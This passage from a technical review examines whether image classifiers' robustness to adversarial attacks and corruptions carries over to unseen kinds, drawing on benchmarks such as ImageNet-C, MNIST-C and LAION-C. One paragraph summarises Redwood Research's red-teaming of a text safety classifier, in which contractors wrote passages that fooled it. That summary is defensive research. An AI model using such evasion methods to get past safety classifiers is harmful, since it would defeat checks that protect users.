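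Each attack is designed to make the network give one particular wrong label, chosen at random. This is harder than making it give just any wrong label, so the results are not comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

The attack strengths need calibration, because almost any network resists a very faint attack and none resists an overwhelming one. For each attack, Kang and colleagues trained networks at a series of strength limits, each double the last, and recorded the best accuracy at each limit. The weakest limit they considered lowers the accuracy of a network trained on that attack by about three points. The strongest lowers it to below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. From this range they chose the six strengths whose best accuracies were closest to those for ℓ∞ attacks, which fall from 84.6% to 12.9%.

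The score described earlier is relative to these best accuracies. For fog they add up to 449.6, so a network whose six accuracies under fog add up to 225 scores 50. The matching is rough, since at the highest strength the best accuracy is 64.7% under fog but 1.1% under the JPEG attack.

The next table gives some of the results on 100 ImageNet categories. The limits are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ2 attacks | Average score, six reserved attacks |
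|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ2, limit 150 | 86.6% | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ (limit 16) and ℓ2 (limit 4,800) | 68.4% | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Protection partly carries over to new types of attack. The stronger ℓ2 training closed 86% of the gap to the reference score of 100 on its own attack and 43% on the reserved attacks. It helped considerably against warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like ℓ2 noise, but not against fog. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training doubled the computation and raised the score by only 0.2 points.

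Very weak ℓ2 training nearly doubles the average score and lowers clean accuracy by only a tenth of a point. AugMix, which uses random edits and no attacks, raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. This is evidence that random variety also gives some protection against attackers, though the network still scored only 1.8 on JPEG attacks. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion pictures helped less, raising its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

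### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Part of the failure to carry over may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that resisting one attack can rule out resisting another, using an artificial task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

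The feature $x_0$ gives the correct label with probability $p_0$. Each of the other features is almost pure noise, shifted slightly towards the label, but together they are informative. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, the shift $\eta$ is 0.02. For the label +1, the sum of the noisy features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

A classifier can rely on $x_0$ or on the sum of the noisy features. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each feature by at most $2\eta=0.04$ cannot reverse the sign of $x_0$, but it can lower every noisy feature by 0.04, which moves the average sum from 200 to −200. An ℓ1 attack whose changes total at most 2 can turn $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but it changes the sum by at most 2. Each classifier therefore resists one attack and fails under the other.

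Using both kinds of feature does not solve the problem, because the two attacks can make opposite labels look the same:

| True label | Attack | Label suggested by $x_0$ | Label suggested by the other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |

The attacked inputs in the first two rows have the same distribution. If a classifier answers +1 to a share $q$ of them, its error rate is $1-q$ in the first row and $q$ in the second, so the two rates add up to 1. The same holds for the last two rows. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer.

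Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts. They place the features on a grid, where the spatial attack can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those positions, but then it loses the one feature that withstands ℓ∞ noise. The average error rate is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

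Real pictures contain many more useful features than Tramèr and Boneh's task does, and they do not take it as evidence that such failures are inevitable in practice. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, error was usually 5 to 10 points higher when they trained on several attacks together than when they trained on each one separately.

### Training on a union

The cost also depends on how the training chooses among the attacks. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared three ways to train on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. The first averages the loss over all three attacks. Another runs them separately and trains on the most harmful result. Their own method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack and chooses among the types at every step:

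$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},\,y\big).$$

Here $v_p$ is the best next step for attack type $p$, and $P_p$ brings the total change back within that type's limit. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from it.

They tested the networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using several search algorithms for each type of attack:

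| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, worst attack | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, worst step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

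Training on ℓ∞ attacks carries over well to ℓ2 attacks, where it is only 4.3 points behind ℓ2 training, but poorly to ℓ1 attacks. Choosing the worst step gives the best protection against the union of these attacks, and against ℓ∞ attacks it falls only 2.7 points short of ℓ∞ training. The trade-off between defending against different attacks is therefore much milder on CIFAR-10 than in the artificial task. It is also milder than in the comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose union included spatial and recolouring attacks.

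The network trained on ℓ1 attacks was not robust even to a different ℓ1 attack. Its accuracy was 69.1% against the gradient-based search used in training, but 8.4% against a gradient-free search within the same limit. A network can thus overfit to one attack algorithm without becoming robust to other attacks of the same type.

### When a new attack lies between known ones

Maini and colleagues also tried leaving ℓ2 attacks out of their method, which lowered accuracy against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST by only about two percentage points.

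A calculation for linear classifiers suggests why the loss could be small. Let $w$ be the classifier's weights and $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ the three limits. An ℓ1 attack can move the output by at most $\epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$, an ℓ∞ attack by $\epsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|$, and an ℓ2 attack by $\epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Since

$$\sum_i w_i^2\le\max_i|w_i|\cdot\sum_i|w_i|,$$

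the ℓ2 attack can never move the output further than the stronger of the other two if $\epsilon_2\le\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. With the MNIST limits of 10 for ℓ1 and 0.3 for ℓ∞, this covers ℓ2 attacks up to 1.73, and the test used 2.0. With the CIFAR-10 limits it covers attacks up to 0.6, and the test used 0.5. The ℓ2 attack was therefore new in name, but much of what it could do was already in the training. (The calculation is only a guide, because networks are not linear and it ignores the fact that pixel values cannot go below black or above white.)

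The two-point figure is weak evidence because it comes only from a gradient-following attack, which can miss large weaknesses. Against ℓ2 attacks of that kind, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks keeps 68.8% accuracy, close to the 70.2% of the network trained on all three types, but its accuracy falls to 13.6% against the full set of ℓ2 attacks. The network behind the two-point figure, which was also trained without ℓ2 attacks, may have a similar weakness.

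This illusion is easy to produce on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. A network can resist ℓ∞ attacks by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, since a change of 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel past the halfway point. Rounding also removes the gradient that attackers follow. But an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2 can push 15 pixels past the halfway point, and a gradient-free search can find which pixels to change.

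### Holding out one corruption

Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a similar test with corruptions in *MNIST-C*. They collected 31 corruptions of handwritten digits, from which they later chose 15 for a benchmark. They took a network trained on clean digits, continued its training on 30 of the corruptions, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 31. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose from 90.4% to only 91.7%. When they trained on all 31, average accuracy reached 98.0%.

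That small average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Test corruption | Clean training | Training on the other 30 | Training on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digit | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Changed size | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% |

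Nine of the 15 benchmark corruptions became easier to classify, and six became harder. The average gain came entirely from shifted digits; average accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell from 93.1% to 92.5%. Fog did not need to be in the training set.

Training on some corruptions did not always protect the network against similar ones. The other 30 corruptions include inverting the whole picture, yet accuracy fell by 16 points on the inverted stripe, which swaps black and white only in a band down the middle. The network may have learnt to judge from part of a picture whether all of it is inverted, which would mislead it when only a stripe is. Training on shifted, rotated and sheared digits also did not protect it against a change of size.

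Robustness to attacks carries over to corruptions on some datasets but not others. On MNIST-C, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a standard network. On brightened digits, it scored 44.6%, compared with 97.3%. Rounding pixels to black or white could explain this failure, because brightening can lift a black background past the halfway point. On CIFAR-10-C, Maini and colleagues found that training against attacks helped. Accuracy was 66.0% with standard training, 75.0% with ℓ∞ training and 82.7% with ℓ2 training. Their network trained on all three attack types reached 74.2%, so adding attack types to ℓ2 training did not help with corruptions.

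### Training on a single distortion

A network can fail on a new distortion that people can barely tell apart from the one it was trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using photographs in 16 everyday categories. The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they were trained on but did extremely poorly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing (about 6%) on uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount. A network trained on uniform noise also failed on salt-and-pepper noise.

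This seems to contradict Rusak and colleagues, who found that training on Gaussian noise helped with other corruptions. But their pretrained network, clean training pictures and tuned noise strength could each explain the difference. Training on a single distortion can therefore carry over to others, but not reliably.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and three standard networks on twelve distortions, collecting about 83,000 human answers. People were more accurate than the networks on most of the distortions, including artificial ones they had probably never seen. A visual system can evidently handle new distortions without practising on each one, though people have had a lifetime of other visual experience.

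### New strengths of a known attack

Changing only the strength of an attack should be easier than changing its type. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five ℓ∞ limits and tested each network at all five:

| Limit in training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
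| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

The overfitting to one strength that Hou and Liu describe happens mainly when a network faces attacks stronger than those it was trained on. Against attacks at 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 is 22.6 points behind the one trained at 8/255. On weaker attacks, the network trained at 8/255 is at most 6.5 points behind the networks trained at those strengths, and at 4/255 it is slightly ahead. Its main drawback is a loss of 11 points of accuracy on clean pictures. Even the 22.6-point gap is less than half the gap that Laidlaw and colleagues found between ℓ∞ and spatial attacks.

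Hou and Liu avoid choosing one strength by giving the network the attack's limit as an extra input, which it uses to rescale its internal signals. Average accuracy over the five limits rises to 74.7%, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary network trained on a mixture of strengths. A defender wouldn't know a real attacker's limit, so the fairer figure is the 73.1% average Hou and Liu got when they always set the input to 8/255. The method also worked well at limits of 3, 5, 6 and 7, but these all lie between limits used in training. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger network of this kind reached only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

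### Separate learners and pretrained networks

If attacks conflict when a network trains on them together, training separate copies might help. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy on each task, such as clean pictures, ℓ∞ attacks or ℓ2 attacks. They keep a running average of the copies' weights, which becomes the final network. Late in training, they reset every copy to this average at regular intervals.

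On CIFAR-10, the version trained on clean pictures and ℓ∞ attacks was 58.1% accurate against ℓ2 attacks, which were new to it. Ordinary adversarial training reached 57.0%, and the version trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks reached 65.1%. Separate copies therefore did little for transfer, and including the new attack did much more. On ImageNet, the two versions scored 58.7% and 59.0%, but the ℓ2 attacks there were weak. Both networks resisted them far better than the ℓ∞ attacks, against which they scored about 36%. (The paper's "union" score is the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, not the worst case.)

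Wang and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with no corruptions in training. Ordinary adversarial training scored 75.2%, and the version with clean pictures and ℓ∞ attacks scored 77.7%. Adding ℓ2 attacks raised that only to 77.8%. Their comparison with older methods is less reliable, because they report 45.8% for multi steepest descent, which scored 74.2% in Maini and colleagues' own test. A difference in severity probably doesn't explain the gap, since ordinary adversarial training scores about 75% in both studies.

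The choice of starting network may matter more than the choice of training attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning used ℓ∞ attacks. The five tests used clean pictures, ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks, ℓ1 attacks and common corruptions, and only the last three were new types. The best network was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on a large labelled set of pictures. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the 30 combinations of dataset and test. On two of the datasets, the best network exceeded 80% in every test.

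Networks that ranked highly in one test also tended to rank highly in the others, with an average correlation of about 0.8. This correlation is useful for choosing a network, but it does not measure how much protection carries over. If every network lost 40 points under a new attack, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The study also averages the absolute values of the correlations, so a strong negative correlation between two kinds of robustness would raise the average as much as a strong positive one.

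### A text classifier trained on human attacks

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried for much higher reliability with text. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), its researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone is injured. Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, some with a tool that suggested which words to change, and the researchers trained the classifier on these failures. The time a contractor needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but these were the kinds of attack used in training. In a later review, the researchers concluded that they had fallen well short of their aim of a classifier with no failures they could find. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text, and the classifier still missed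 some flagrant descriptions of injury. Poor choices in the training process could also explain the result, so the researchers did not conclude that the approach cannot work.

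## Was the test corruption really unseen?

A network that does well on a held-out corruption may have learnt to cope with distortion in general, or it may have trained on similar-looking images made with a different operation. Researchers usually guard against the second possibility by removing any training operation that shares a name with a test corruption, as AugMix did, but this does not remove operations with different names that produce similar images.

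### Shifted copies that act as motion blur

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks, each with a single basic operation such as a shift or a colour change, and blended several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does. Although none of the networks trained on motion blur, those trained with geometric operations did much better on motion-blurred pictures than a standard network, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

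For example, a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a sharp edge. Shifting the row right by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and shifting it by two gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of the three rows is 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1. A camera that moves by two pixels during the exposure records the same soft edge.

### Measuring the resemblance

To find such look-alikes systematically, Mintun and colleagues compare how transformations affect the internal signals of a network. They take a classifier trained without any of the transformations under study and read the signals $\hat f(x)$ in its last layer before the output. Each transformation $t$ then gets a position, which is the average change it causes in those signals:

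$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations with nearby positions affect the network in similar ways, even if they change different pixels. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is the distance from the corruption's average position to the closest of many sampled augmentations $A$:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

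Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance. It uses the closest sample because a network can learn from rare training examples. Suppose that impulse noise is at position (4, 0) and motion blur is at (0, 4), and that an augmentation method uses blur 99% of the time and impulse noise 1% of the time. The method's average position is (0.04, 3.96), which is 5.6 away from impulse noise, but its closest sample is at distance zero. When they trained networks on mixtures of these two corruptions, the error on impulse noise stayed low unless impulse noise made up almost none of the training data.

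They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, networks trained with augmentations closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness.

A larger subset has more variety and is also more likely to include a sample close to the test corruptions, so these correlations cannot separate the two explanations. Another experiment by Mintun and colleagues separates them better because it fixes the number of transformations. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, ranked them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained on a fixed number of them. About 1,000 random transformations did as well as AugMix's full range, and about 100 of the closest did better. Training on the closest transformations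 gained only about one percentage point over AugMix, while the most distant lost about five.

If training already includes a helpful transformation occasionally, a targeted search that uses it all the time adds little to average accuracy. The experiment did not measure worst-case accuracy, where search has its clearest advantage.

### Ten corruptions unlike the old ones

If augmentation helps because it resembles the test, it should help less on a test that looks different. Mintun and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), starting from 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online.

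A heavier distortion usually moves the network's signals further, so choosing corruptions by distance alone would have produced a harder test. Mintun and colleagues therefore assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five strengths, and required a standard network's average error on each candidate to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. For every corruption in a candidate, they measured the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to these distances on average. The ten include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles, several unusual kinds of noise, and a refraction effect. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods fail.

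These are the results for a ResNet-50. They are plain error rates, not relative to AlexNet's.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
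| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost at least a third of its gain. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the picture, lost seven-eighths of its gain. It is as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C but barely better than standard training on ImageNet-C̄. The adversarial noise of Rusak and colleagues lost about three-fifths, and AugMix and DeepAugment lost about two-fifths. Training on a broad range of distortions therefore seems to matter more here than whether a search chose them.

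ImageNet-C̄ is not simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as their design or more training data. These networks' errors did not consistently rise from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C̄, with changes ranging from −3.4 to +1.1 points.

The size of the loss depends heavily on which corruptions the test contains. Every method improved a lot on blue noise, which resembles impulse noise even though the two are far apart by the distance measure. Without blue noise and checkerboards, the error is 57.4% for standard training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, so the last two gain almost nothing. AugMix is still about three points better. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on inverse sparkles by only about two.

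Later figures are less clear. In the 2026 comparison from *Suppress and Diversify* given earlier, AugMix's gain did not shrink on the new corruptions, though it was small on both tests.

### Which corruptions a benchmark leaves out

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compares corruptions by training networks on them instead of measuring distances. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network more robust to the other.

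They train three networks of the same design: a standard one ($s$), one that also sees corruption $c_1$ in training ($m_1$), and one that also sees $c_2$ ($m_2$). A network's robustness score $R$ for a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

$$O=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

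Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the test corruption. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if training on one doesn't help with the other.

Here is an invented example for blur and noise, in which all three networks are 80% accurate on clean pictures:

| Network | Accuracy under blur | $R$, blur | Accuracy under noise | $R$, noise |
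|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 0.5 | 32% | 0.4 |
| Trained on blur | 72% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Trained on noise | 56% | 0.7 | 64% | 0.8 |

Training on blur improves performance under noise by 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, a fraction of 0.25. Training on noise improves performance under blur by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, a fraction of 0.5. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

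An average can hide an effect that works in only one direction. If training on blur had lowered the noise score from 0.4 to 0.2, the two fractions would be −0.5 and 0.5. They would average to an overlapping score of zero, even though training on noise helped with blur.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 ImageNet categories. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably, and all damage fine texture. A method that helps with damaged texture can therefore improve many of the 15 results at once.

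They also found two corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover, each with an overlapping score of zero against all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. "Border" paints a strip 10 to 45 pixels wide, in a single shade, around the edge of a 224-pixel picture. "Obstruction" covers a randomly placed square, 50 to 120 pixels wide, with a single shade. The next table gives errors relative to AlexNet's. The "texture group" is the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation.

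| Training | Texture group | Other seven in ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| Stylised pictures | 71% | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| AugMix | 66% | 65% | 50% | 63% |
| Adversarial noise | 60% | 68% | 58% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 59% | 63% | 60% | 72% |

DeepAugment improves most on ImageNet-C but is the worst of the five on both new corruptions. An engineer who chose a network by its ImageNet-C score could pick one that is worse at recognising a school bus behind a signpost. AugMix does slightly better than standard training on borders, perhaps because it shifts and rotates pictures, which can leave blank strips at their edges.

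A follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), applied the score to 40 corruptions and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into six groups. Five of the groups are spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. In a check on 21 other models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. Groups of this kind make it possible to measure whether, for example, linear motion blur is a new type of corruption or a variant of defocus blur, which can't be determined from the names alone.

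### When the training data come from the web

Researchers know roughly what images a network was trained on if it used only ImageNet, but much less if it used LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched this collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated pictures. A web-trained network that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have trained on real examples of the test corruptions.

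The same question arises with paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered a large network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a labelled set of about 14 million pictures, lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Instagram has many renditions, while ImageNet's collectors excluded them.

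*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* tests this explanation by filtering renditions out of web data before training. Networks trained on the remaining natural pictures were not robust to renditions, and the study concludes that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation. This supports the explanation directly for artistic style, but only indirectly for blur and noise.

### LAION-C

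Nobody can easily remove every blurred picture from the web, so Li and colleagues instead designed six distortions that should be rare there:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitch moves parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, roughly vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
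- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied these at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

The LAION-C paper used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to check that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. FID summarises the signals a neural network produces for each collection of pictures by their average and spread, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. The distance from LAION, a collection of web pictures, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

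A larger FID does not prove that the distortions are absent from the web, because FID compares whole collections and a small number of similar pictures hardly affects it. But the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur suggests that a small number can be enough to learn from. If one LAION picture in 10,000 were a photographic mosaic, the collection would contain 40,000 of them.

Li and colleagues also take the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as a sign that it is newer to them. This is weaker evidence, because the lower accuracy could also come from the test's difficulty. They set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision network could only guess. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their new test to that of the old one.

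The study tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person looked at 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and chose one of the 16 classes for each, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Average" covers all six distortions.

| Model or people | Average | Mosaic | Glitch | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
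| EVA (giant version) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best person for each distortion | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The best model beats even a composite of the best people. This is a large change from 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better than models on most distortions. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the best models really have become better at handling the unexpected.

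However, the lead comes from distortions that cover part of the picture or change its brightness, and people remain slightly ahead on mosaics and glitches. The strongest stickers hide about 92% of the object, so a model that still answers correctly is probably using the background. EVA learnt partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help with covered objects. If so, the stickers and shapes were not entirely new to it. But this explanation is incomplete, because BEiT v2 learnt in a similar way and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

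### Can anyone solve the benchmark?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the pictures. Li and colleagues tested whether they had by training a large vision network on about 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitches. On clean pictures, it fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Most of the distorted pictures must therefore still contain enough information to classify them.

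This does not hold at every strength. With the strongest stickers, the trained network reached only 14.3% accuracy, so many of those pictures may be impossible to classify. The figures for two of the distortions are also inconsistent. The paper reports 64.4% accuracy on geometric shapes before training, but its results for the five strengths average about 12%. For stickers, it reports 24.6%, but the five strengths average about 45%.

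The experiment also shows how quickly a benchmark can stop measuring robustness to new distortions. LAION-C is public, and a developer who trained on similar pictures could raise a model's score by tens of points without improving it on other new distortions. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

### Models in 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Researchers working with smaller vision networks still find LAION-C hard. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tests methods that adjust a network while it is in use. It uses ImageNet-C at the highest severity but LAION-C only at the middle severity, because LAION-C is so difficult.

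Web training does not guarantee a good score on ImageNet-C either. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which learnt from captioned web pictures, averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C without further training. Its accuracy is 55.0% on pictures with altered brightness but 13.0% on pictures with Gaussian noise. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adapting CLIP during the test raises its average by 11.6 points, to 36.1%. Many of the models that Li and colleagues tested did much better on ImageNet-C, but several of them were large and had trained further on ImageNet. So a network trained on web pictures may not have learnt to handle a corruption, even if the web contains examples of it.

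### Evidence from real blurry photographs

Defenders of ImageNet-C argue that a test corruption does not need to be strange if it resembles what cameras produce. Hendrycks and colleagues compared errors on their 1,000 real blurry photographs, which came from Flickr, with errors on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
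| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylised pictures | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The methods rank in almost the same order in both columns, and every method that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a useful stand-in for real corruption.

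The improvements are much smaller on the real photographs, though. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only seven on real blur. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the margin of error on 1,000 photographs is about three points either way. An engineer could use ImageNet-C to choose between these methods, but not to predict how much they will help.

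Mintun and colleagues propose that gains carry over from artificial corruptions to real ones when the two look alike, which fits these results as well as their own. Artificial blur looks like real blur, so the ranking carries over. DeepAugment did not help with French shopfronts, which do not look like artificial blur. The comparison with real photographs is therefore good evidence that training helps with real blur, but it does not show that the same networks can handle a distortion unlike anything in their training.

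### Do artificial distortions matter?

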